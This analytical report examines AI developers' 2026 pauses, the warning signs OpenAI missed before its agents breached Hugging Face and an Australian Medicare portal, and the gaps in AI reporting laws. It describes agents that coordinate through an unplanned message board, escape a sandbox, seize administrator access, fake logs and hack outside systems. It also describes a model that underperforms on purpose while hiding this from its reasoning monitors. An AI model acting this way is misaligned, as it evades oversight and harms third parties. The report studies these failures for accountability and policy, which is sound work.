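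OpenAI found similar evidence in its own tests, in which staff told the models to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects and to hide that they were doing so. A monitor that read the models' reasoning caught nearly every such answer from Sol, but fewer than 11% of those from Astra. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model ever tried this covertly. The company has mostly seen such evasion when it told the model to evade, and monitors that also saw the model's actions did much better in some tests. Still, a score below a threshold will be less reassuring for a model of this kind than it would have been for Sol.

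The evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol has a similar weakness. In a test based on the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI gave models very hard tasks and a decoy system they could attack instead. Sol tried to attack it in 56% of cases and Astra in none. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that the absence of failures in its tests did not establish that the model was reliable elsewhere. One reason is that references to being tested appeared in Astra's reasoning in about 9% of simulated coding tasks, compared with under 3% for Sol.

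OpenAI published only a summary of its safeguards report because the full version contains details that could help attackers. Its internal Safety Advisory Group used the full version to make a recommendation, and the company's leaders decided that the safeguards were sufficient. Outside tests helped find weaknesses, but everyone who judged whether enough of them had been fixed worked for OpenAI.

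The restrictions had drawbacks for OpenAI and its customers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports the company's warning that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security. They would also stop some organisations from using Astra to find flaws in their own systems.

### Anthropic's delay without an incident

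In mid-August, while OpenAI was slowing down, Anthropic argued that its most capable models did not need a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. By the start of September, it had disclosed its own pause. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government test.

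On 30 November, Anthropic announced a delay that it said no incident had caused. Amodei postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for the next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted the time to protect the model's weights better and to improve alignment. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

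Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. It has not published a test that the model or its security must pass, and training will begin unless the company decides otherwise. OpenAI's rule for Astra work in August instead kept each activity paused until it met the new controls.

Three weeks before the announcement, Anthropic had told regulators that it had met its threshold for automated research. Amodei presented the delay as voluntary, and crossing the threshold does not by itself require one.

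Six weeks is a short time to improve a large company's security, but Amodei called it "substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that he also thinks they are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers. Six weeks would use up 12% to 23% of such a lead. METR had estimated earlier in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. If so, the delay holds back about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have in 2025.

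Amodei also proposed an industry-wide rule requiring developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version on its own. If a developer took 120 days to build a successor once it started using a new model, and made no progress while waiting, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by 12% and the proposed rule would lengthen it by 50% to 75%. The real effect would be smaller, because staff could keep working with the older model. Since Anthropic's wait is much shorter, its trial will show whether a waiting period is workable but not much about whether a company would accept a delay of 60 to 90 days.

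The company's shares, which had begun trading eleven days earlier, closed 15.9% higher that day. The rise may have had little to do with the delay, as rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI against encryption.

Critics of Anthropic were less satisfied. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its offices had demanded a ban on using AI to build more capable AI. After the announcement, Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed with several of Amodei's proposals for legislation but called the company's standard of safety "woefully inadequate". Mowshowitz argues that by competing at the frontier, Anthropic draws other companies into a race towards more powerful AI, even if it also encourages them to be more careful.

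### Can voluntary restraint replace a tripwire?

The events of 2026 support discretion more than the earlier history of banks and shuttles does. Companies stopped work for reasons that no capability threshold covered. OpenAI paused training after a breach by models below the Critical level, and Anthropic postponed a model that did not yet exist and so could not have failed a test. On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers were concerned about unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI's framework has no level above Critical, so once Astra had reached that level, a more dangerous successor had no further cyber threshold to cross.

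Discretion also let OpenAI fit the response to the problem. It restarted safe work first and prioritized research on safety and alignment, whereas a complete halt would have stopped the people trying to fix the fault. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that companies should take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards rather than slow down by a fixed amount. Companies that rely on scarce researchers also cannot entirely ignore their concerns. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, thought that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if it had not paused.

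The first argument for a tripwire is that each company ended its pause when it was satisfied by its own standard. Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, welcomed the pauses but told Fortune that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions. In mid-August the two leading companies, both of which had models that escaped control during tests, gave the public opposite answers about whether a pause was necessary. A company has little reason to pause if it cannot predict when a competitor will pause or check that the competitor has done so.

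These pauses also cost the companies relatively little. They lasted weeks and came when incidents had made safety a public concern and more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow development. OpenAI said that its new controls had caused great cost and delay, but it still released Astra 27 days after announcing that the model might be Critical. No company is yet known to have withheld a model for a year while losing customers to a rival.

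*Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm* describes a hypothetical case closer to that. Anthropic's own policy forces it to delay a dangerous model, the delay costs it perhaps $2 billion a day in market value, and the company probably tries the cheapest fixes first. This is a fair warning about tripwires, because a costly trigger creates pressure to declare the problem solved. But a voluntary pause would create the same pressure, and managers could end the pause without declaring the problem solved.

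Discretion and a tripwire protect against different failures. Managers who are free to stop can respond to a danger that nobody defined in advance, as they did after the Hugging Face breach. A tripwire is meant for cases where managers see the danger but would still prefer to continue. The pauses of 2026 provide little evidence about what would happen in such cases. Even the Astra case only partly tested a tripwire, because OpenAI chose the safeguards, when to make the designation, and who judged the result.

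Amodei has defended Anthropic's freedom to decide for itself, but he does not think such freedom is enough for the industry. In the November essay, he opposes a general pause but calls for legislation that would block the training or release of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. Under such a law, a company losing money by waiting would not be the one to decide when to resume.

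## The alerts at OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026 followed a breach in which its models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI staff had seen three warnings before the breach, the first more than six weeks earlier. They let the work continue after the first two warnings, and after the third they stopped it but restarted it within two days.

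Two accounts of the case appeared on 26 August 2026. OpenAI's technical report covers the whole sequence of events. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, covers what the agents did. An agent here is a copy of an AI model that works through a task using software tools.

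METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July. It could also remove non-public information from the text, although METR reports that no unmarked deletion mattered to its conclusions. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its response to the incident, and the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication. The account of which staff saw each warning and what they decided therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

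### What a team saw in May

In May OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated computers that limit what a model can reach, and many were not allowed to use the internet or contact one another. But they could fetch software from a shared internal store called Artifactory. On 12 May an agent left a note there asking other agents for a missing file. Others found such notes and added their own, and the store became a message board that nobody at OpenAI had planned. By 26 May some agents were also reaching the internet without permission.

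Around that date, an internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access. Both observations needed little interpretation. Because the agent had no permission to go online, a single connection was enough to cross the threshold, and the team had seen more than one. But OpenAI has not identified any rule that required action at that point, such as stopping the run or telling a senior manager.

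OpenAI has not named the team or disclosed whether the team could stop a training run. The leaders who handled the security incident in July did not know about the message board, so either the team told no one else or the information did not reach those leaders.

### The decision of 27 June

On 27 June a security monitoring tool raised an alert because something was scanning OpenAI's research network for open connections. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. They found agents using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the evaluation did not have to stop.

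Every step before that decision had worked. The tool detected the activity, and the responders traced it to its source. They had two weeks before the breach. Stopping the evaluation would have interrupted the agents and given staff time to learn more. It might not have prevented a later breach, because the models had already learned to work this way.

In its account, OpenAI does not say who received the advice, whether anyone senior reviewed it, or whether the on-call staff could have stopped the run themselves. OpenAI cites no rule that required a halt, and its published safety framework called only for a review.

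The staff's response is partly defensible, because an evaluation of hacking ability produces suspicious traffic by design and most alerts from it probably need no action. OpenAI has not disclosed how many such alerts its staff received, so it is hard to judge how unusual this one looked. But the responders had investigated further and confirmed that agents OpenAI meant to keep apart were cooperating.

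They also seem to have missed a more serious event the day before, when agents gained administrator control of Artifactory. OpenAI first mentions responders finding evidence of this on 5 July. They might have found it sooner if they had paused the run while they looked further. A pause only delays a test result, so the cost-loss rule justifies one even when serious harm is unlikely.

### A repair and a restart in July

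The agents kept control of Artifactory for another week. Late on 4 July their traffic overloaded the store and it stopped working, which led to an alert on 5 July. Responders found the unauthorised administrator account, took the store offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. By 6 July they had removed a shared password, blocked the routes they knew about and put a rebuilt store online. According to METR, OpenAI also paused some evaluations while it investigated, and approved a restart on 7 July.

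This time, people with the authority to shut down a service knew that agents had taken it over. According to OpenAI, they did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' messages mattered. Responders had identified the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in May.

Someone who knew only about the administrator account would see a software flaw and reasonably block it. If they had also known that agents had been exchanging messages for weeks, they might have asked what the models were learning from it. Some of these models were in training at the time, and training reinforces whatever earns a reward. Rebuilding the store erased the messages but did not change the models. On 8 July agents set up a new message board, and OpenAI notes that the model behind these agents had trained while the earlier board and internet access were available.

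Agents also regained access to the internet just after midnight on 8 July, about three hours after the earliest run that METR reviewed began. Neither account names the person who approved the restart or describes the evidence that person saw. A US reactor that exceeds a safety limit needs the regulator's approval to restart, but OpenAI has not described any similar condition for restarting its evaluations in July.

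### Twelve days without an alert

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. METR found that roughly 1,200 agents used the main new message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

By this stage, very little time was left to act on a warning. Within three hours of the first message on that board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Once they could run commands on a single Hugging Face server, they gained administrator access to several of the company's systems in less than 13 hours. Credit Suisse's risk committees took a month or more to see a breach of limits, which would have been too slow here.

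OpenAI reports no alert from its own systems between the restart on 7 July and 19 July. But many of the agents, including the most important coordinators of the attack, stopped suddenly at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. METR thinks an outside process probably killed them but could not establish what it was. OpenAI's report gives no explanation, so it is unknown whether someone at OpenAI ended those runs, perhaps for a reason unrelated to the attack.

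Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not know about its agents' part in the breach until a week later.

The alert that finally led OpenAI to stop the work concerned its own internal systems, and at first nobody connected it with Hugging Face.

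| Time on 19 July (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts staff to unusual use of credentials linked to Artifactory |
| 14:43 | Agents steal access keys and use cloud credentials to read 956 stored secrets |
| 15:59 | Agents take full control of one of the machines that run Artifactory |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |

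Five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first stop. OpenAI has not explained what the responders did in that time or who ordered the stop. The delay also made the next warning less reliable, because the stolen secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation. OpenAI then blocked the evaluation from running anywhere. It disclosed its part in the breach on 21 July.

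By then executives were receiving regular reports and staff from across the company were working on the response, so a lack of authority was no longer delaying it. Finding every copy of the models still took time. OpenAI believed it had shut down all work involving the main model's family by 23 July, but found another copy in use on 29 July. It is now building a tool that can find and halt evaluations across the company.

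In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) credited its security team with discovering the activity and did not mention the May and June warnings. Five weeks later, it disclosed the on-call staff's decision.

### Could have or should have

OpenAI offers several explanations for its slow response. It monitored models' written reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. It had also switched off some safeguards so that the test would measure the models' full ability. Axios reports that later testing led OpenAI to believe the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the breach.

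Another explanation is that the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into OpenAI's existing categories of safety and security incidents, so recognising it could take expertise from several teams. This fits the events of 27 June well. Security staff know what a network scan looks like, but a model-training specialist would have been more likely to ask why isolated agents were working together.

In the technical report, OpenAI wrote that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published the same day, it wrote "should have" instead, conceding that staff ought to have acted earlier, not just that they could have. OpenAI also acknowledged in the summary that weaknesses in how it escalated early signs had contributed to the incident.

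Critics reply that staff did not need hindsight, because they recognised the forbidden behaviour when it happened. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes the company as missing several warnings and failing to act on them. Forlini criticises the monitoring as inadequate. That is fair for the twelve days after the restart, but in June the monitoring tool worked and people decided to carry on.

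The critics are right about what staff knew, but hindsight has more effect on judgements of how serious the situation looked at the time. OpenAI calls the breach the first known unauthorised attack by a group of AI agents, so the on-call staff could hardly have been expected to predict an attack on another company. They could still see that the sandbox was not keeping the agents apart, and that was enough reason to pause the evaluation.

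### Thirty minutes to rule out a real alarm

Under a rule OpenAI announced on 18 August, automated monitors now examine a model's internal activity, written reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning. The rule covers models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the breach. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concerning finding. If the monitors find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity if they cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive.

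The new rule reverses the burden of proof. On 27 June the evaluation continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, staff need a reason to let an evaluation continue, so an inconclusive investigation leads to a pause. In the Challenger decision, by contrast, inconclusive data counted against stopping the launch.

The reversal is incomplete because someone still has to carry out the pause. Under the system OpenAI described in August, a run would continue if nobody answered the page. OpenAI was working on ending evaluations automatically when the paged staff did not respond, and its long-term aim was automatic shutdown for severe cases. By 1 September, it said its monitoring for the Astra model could itself stop potentially unauthorised activity.

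The earlier warnings show what the rule would and would not have covered.

| Point in the sequence | Effect the rule would have had |
|---|---|
| Late May: staff see messages and internet access | None unless a monitor also raised an alert, since the 30 minutes start with a page |
| 27 June: alert about network scanning | A pause, if the alert had the highest priority and staff did not dismiss it as a false positive |
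| 7 July: evaluations restart | None, because the rule covers when to pause and not when to resume |
| 19 July: alert about credentials | A pause by 12:33, if the alert had the highest priority, over two hours before agents read the stored secrets |

Whether the responders would have had to pause the evaluation in the 27 June case depends on what counts as a false positive. If the term covers only reports of activity that did not happen, they would have had to pause, because they had confirmed that the activity was real. If it also covers real activity that staff consider harmless, they could have made the same decision as before and recorded the alert as a false positive. OpenAI's description does not make clear which meaning applies. A stricter wording would require a pause whenever the activity is real, and let whoever approves the restart judge whether it is harmful.

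The 30-minute limit also applies only to the most severe alerts, and a scan of an internal network during a hacking test might not have qualified. OpenAI is writing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, with a set response for each level of severity. Its examples include unauthorised coordination between agents and attempts to get around a boundary, so the message board would probably have been covered.

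Paging three teams should make it more likely that the right specialist hears of a problem. It could also lead each team to wait for the others, and OpenAI has not said what happens if they disagree. OpenAI promised in its August plan to clarify who can decide to pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart. The restart matters as much as the pause, because OpenAI stopped the agents on 5 July and then let them resume while they could still get around the sandbox.

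### The cost of monitoring and false pages

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, though the figure varies widely between tasks. With a fixed supply of chips, a 20% increase means the models can do about 17% less work (100/120 is about 83%), whether or not anything goes wrong.

Suppose that pausing an evaluation for a day costs $200,000 in delay, and that the pause would prevent a breach costing $50 million. Under the cost-loss rule, a pause is worthwhile whenever the chance of a breach is above 0.4%, so OpenAI could accept more than 200 unnecessary pauses for each breach it prevented.

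The staff may run out of time before the money runs out. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July evaluations. If monitors wrongly sent a page for one agent in 1,000, a batch of 20,000 would produce 20 false pages. Examining them one at a time, for half an hour each, would take ten hours. If they all arrived in the same hour, the teams would have to pause most of the batch or dismiss alerts without examining them properly. OpenAI's August documents give no false-alarm rate, so it is unclear how close the teams are to this point.

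### Evidence that the rule works

OpenAI's main evidence is a test of the new monitors on the old incident, from which it concluded that they would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, because some agents wrote in their reasoning that what they were doing was probably outside their task. But OpenAI had already used its findings from the investigation to make the monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour, so they might do worse on a new problem. Monitors that read written reasoning are also less reliable with a model that can hide its intentions, as Astra did in OpenAI's tests.

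A page one day before the breach would also have given staff much less time than the 27 June alert, which came two weeks before. Earlier detection would have helped only if the people who received the page had stopped the work. The retrospective test runs only the monitors, so it cannot show how staff would have responded.

Later events give little direct evidence about the teams either. The halt to the GPT-6.1 Astra rollout in September shows that staff concerns could reach people with the authority to stop a product, but it was a decision about a release and reveals little about what happens when a monitor pages three teams at night during an evaluation.

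A better test would record when the activity began, when the teams received the page, and when the work stopped for each real alert, much as the 7-1-7 target does for outbreaks. Drills with staged alerts could supply the same figures before another incident occurs. OpenAI published these times for 19 July, but does not appear to have done so for any alert since it introduced the rule.

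## Legal duties to act on and report AI warnings

OpenAI decided for itself what to publish about the Hugging Face breach, and when. A law on catastrophic AI risks has been in force in California, OpenAI's home state, since January 2026. But at a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the state's emergency services office said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

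A law can strengthen a developer's own trigger by penalising the company for ignoring it, or by requiring the company to warn someone outside the company. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that do both to some extent. None of these laws sets a level of AI capability at which a developer must stop.

### Three laws compared

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and amendments signed on 27 March 2026 align it with California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The EU's AI Act applies to the most capable general-purpose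 models sold in Europe. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 that sets out how a company can comply with the Act.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Must developers follow their own frameworks? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they have signed the code |
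| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
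| Level of ability at which the law requires a halt | None | None | None |

Under the EU code, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, property or the environment.

The EU also comes closest to requiring a halt. Companies that sign the code promise to continue developing or selling a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, using criteria they write themselves. The Commission can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have barred the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments dropped that ban.

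### When a company's promise becomes a legal duty

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that includes their thresholds for dangerous abilities, and to comply with it. If a developer commits in its framework to halt, it violates the law by continuing.

It is less clear which promises this covers. OpenAI promises to halt at the Critical level in its Preparedness Framework, but a court might enforce only the separate document in which the company explains how it meets the law. A developer can also change its framework without anyone's approval if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. By contrast, a bank cannot change the duty to close failing banks, because Congress wrote it into law.

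Companies may have a legal incentive to make vague promises, because the state can fine a company that breaks a promise to halt but has little to enforce if the company promised only to consider its options.

The penalty is small for companies of this size. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million while revising the bill, according to a California Assembly analysis. If a halt cost a developer $5 million a day, a $1 million fine would be less than the cost of five hours of delay, although a court could find several violations in one episode.

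Only California's attorney general can sue for these penalties, and no case under SB 53 seems to have become public. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing a model with High cyber ability without the protections against misaligned behaviour that its framework required. OpenAI denied this. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the group alleged in September that OpenAI had released Astra without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

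California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes claims of public nuisance and unfair business practices, which rest on laws that apply to any company. The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment. A suit like this can address conduct that no threshold covers, but it comes after the harm and may take years.

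### Why the breach was not reportable

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident that a developer must report:

- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
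- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The breach injured nobody, so only the last kind could have applied. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concludes that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers only deception during a test designed to elicit deception, and ExploitGym tested whether models could hack. Two weeks after the hearing, METR reported that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. A lawyer could argue that the faked logs made the breach reportable, but would still have to show that it revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

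The gap was partly deliberate. The Assembly's analysis also records that legislators narrowed some categories to incidents that result in harm. That turned a warning system into one that mostly uses lagging indicators, because it can miss a model that escapes and hurts nobody, which is the kind of early sign a state would want to hear about. The emergency services office told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That aim is fair, but a model breaking into another company is far from a routine incident.

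Even when an incident must be reported, the people affected might not learn of it. The developer sends its report to the state, which keeps it confidential. If a model has entered someone's system, SB 53 does not require anyone to tell the owner.

OpenAI's leaders opposed an earlier, stricter California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. After the breach, the company asked for a stronger law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI wants the law to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

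### The Medicare portal

Three weeks before the Hugging Face attack, another OpenAI agent was researching public medical spending for an internal test. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it hacked the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that officials later tabled in parliament.

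| Step | Date in 2026 | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | – |
| OpenAI has recorded the incident internally | 12 August | 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September | 29 days |
| Staff find the email | 11 September | About 36 hours |
| Staff confirm the flaw | 15 September | 4 days |
| The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials know | 19 September | 4 days |

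OpenAI found the breach during a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs. A month later, it emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public. OpenAI said it had spent that month "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met Sam Altman about a week before the government was formally informed, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

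A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of this delay. If a 72-hour rule had covered the incident, and the 72 hours had started on 12 August, Australia would have known by 15 August, 26 days before the email. But 54 of the 83 days before the email had already passed when OpenAI recorded the breach. No reporting deadline could have shortened that period, just as Thailand's disease-reporting rules could not speed up detection.

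The agency's own handling delayed the news from reaching senior officials by nine days. Services Australia had no reason to expect an AI company to report a break-in through a public inbox, but a reporting law would need a recipient who reads the message immediately and knows whom to call.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor. The delay mattered more because the portal stayed open to anyone else who found the same flaw. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said that the time between someone detecting a vulnerability and someone exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. If so, even 72 hours is too long for a developer to wait after learning of a vulnerability in someone else's system.

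CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament in October that they could choose whether to notify the government, and that they would welcome a law requiring them to. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review, including mandatory reporting. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes plans for a regulator that could impose significant penalties, and a possible offence of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

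### The account OpenAI did not refer to police

OpenAI found the Medicare breach late, but in another case it had a timely warning. In June 2025 an automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who had described scenarios of gun violence. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* relays a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not call the police.

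On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school, and then died by suicide. OpenAI contacted the police after the shootings.

OpenAI's threshold for referring a user to police was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* reports that OpenAI had not identified credible or imminent planning. The decision not to refer the user was defensible on that wording, because the attack was more than seven months away and nothing public suggests that the user had named a date or a place. But a threshold that requires imminence excludes most early warnings by definition, and police have very little time to act when someone does meet it.

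OpenAI told CityNews that it had a high threshold for referrals because referring too many people raises privacy concerns and an unannounced police visit can be distressing (*Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence*, 2026). A lower threshold could also create an unmanageable number of police visits. Suppose that staff flag 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, that five of their owners would go on to attack someone, and that a police visit prevents one attack in ten. Referring every account would then mean 20,000 visits for each attack prevented. Police had already visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns, so nobody knows whether a referral from OpenAI would have changed anything.

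In a letter to Canadian ministers later in February, OpenAI wrote that it had made the threshold "more flexible", because a user may pose a risk of imminent violence without discussing the target, means and timing. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that the company would have referred the account to police under the new rule. OpenAI also found a second account linked to Van Rootselaar and promised to get better at detecting people who return after a ban.

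According to the letter, OpenAI changed the threshold "several months ago", which places the change before the shooting. The company would not tell Global News exactly when. It had a logged case that met the new threshold but did not refer it to the police until people had died. An organisation that lowers a threshold can apply the new one to warnings already on file, and here that check might have brought the account to the attention of the police before the shooting.

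None of the three AI laws would have required a referral. SB 53's 24-hour reporting duty applies only to critical safety incidents, which do not include a user's plan to shoot people.

### Powers to stop a model

Proposals in California would go further than SB 53. In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes, including wider reporting of "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists recommendations released on 18 November, including a 48-hour deadline for critical incidents, mandatory independent testing and a requirement that developers show they can shut down their models. The state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors, according to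 Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Of these, the cap comes closest to a legal capability threshold.

Officials could also order an emergency shutdown if a system posed an imminent danger and its developer could not or would not contain it. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom wants legislators to pass a bill within 30 days, before he leaves office. Legislators return on 7 December.

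The shutdown power would depend on the reporting rule to alert the state in time. OpenAI had begun stopping the ExploitGym runs before it told the public about the attack, so by then the state would have had little left to shut down. If the network alert of 27 June had counted as a loss-of-control incident, a 48-hour deadline would have required OpenAI to report it to the state by 29 June, twelve days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Officials would still have had to recognise the alert's importance, which OpenAI's own staff did not.

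The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. In September 2025 senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would bar a developer from releasing an advanced model unless it took part in a federal testing programme. A bad test result would not by itself block the release under this bill, but it would under the law that Amodei called for in November 2026. A bipartisan group of state attorneys general has also urged Congress to regulate large models immediately, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

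### Keeping the rules up to date

One objection to legal triggers is that AI changes faster than legislatures can amend a statute. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, describes a dilemma in which acting too early can entrench ineffective policies and acting too late leaves people exposed. SB 53 deals with this by letting developers set the thresholds and by collecting evidence for later laws.

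The breach exposed a weakness in the law within seven months of the law taking effect. Legislators had heard warnings about loss of control but chose to require actual harm for most reports, so the weakness came more from a compromise than from a change in technology that no one could have foreseen. Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, believes the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the breach. Newsom had objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security".

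Legislators can also assign an agency to keep a rule current. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions of the models and developers that the law covers. This requirement doesn't cover the list of reportable incidents, which is the part that failed. New York has given its Department of Financial Services broad power to write rules, so the department may be able to correct a mistake without waiting for a new statute.

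The objection is stronger against a required halt than against a required report. A reporting threshold that is too low wastes some staff time, but a halt threshold set at the wrong level could stop a harmless model for months or let a dangerous one proceed because its score fell just short.

### Reasons not to look

Reporting duties may also discourage companies from looking for problems. SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a company can avoid having to report some incidents by not searching its records.

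Raising the penalty for not reporting incidents helps only with those a company already knows about, and it gives the company more reason to avoid finding out about others. Suppose that reporting an incident costs a company $2 million in lawsuits and lost business, and that outsiders have a one in five chance of finding out if it doesn't report. The penalty for hiding the incident would have to exceed $10 million to make reporting cheaper. That is ten times California's maximum, though the EU could fine a company with €20 billion in turnover up to €600 million.

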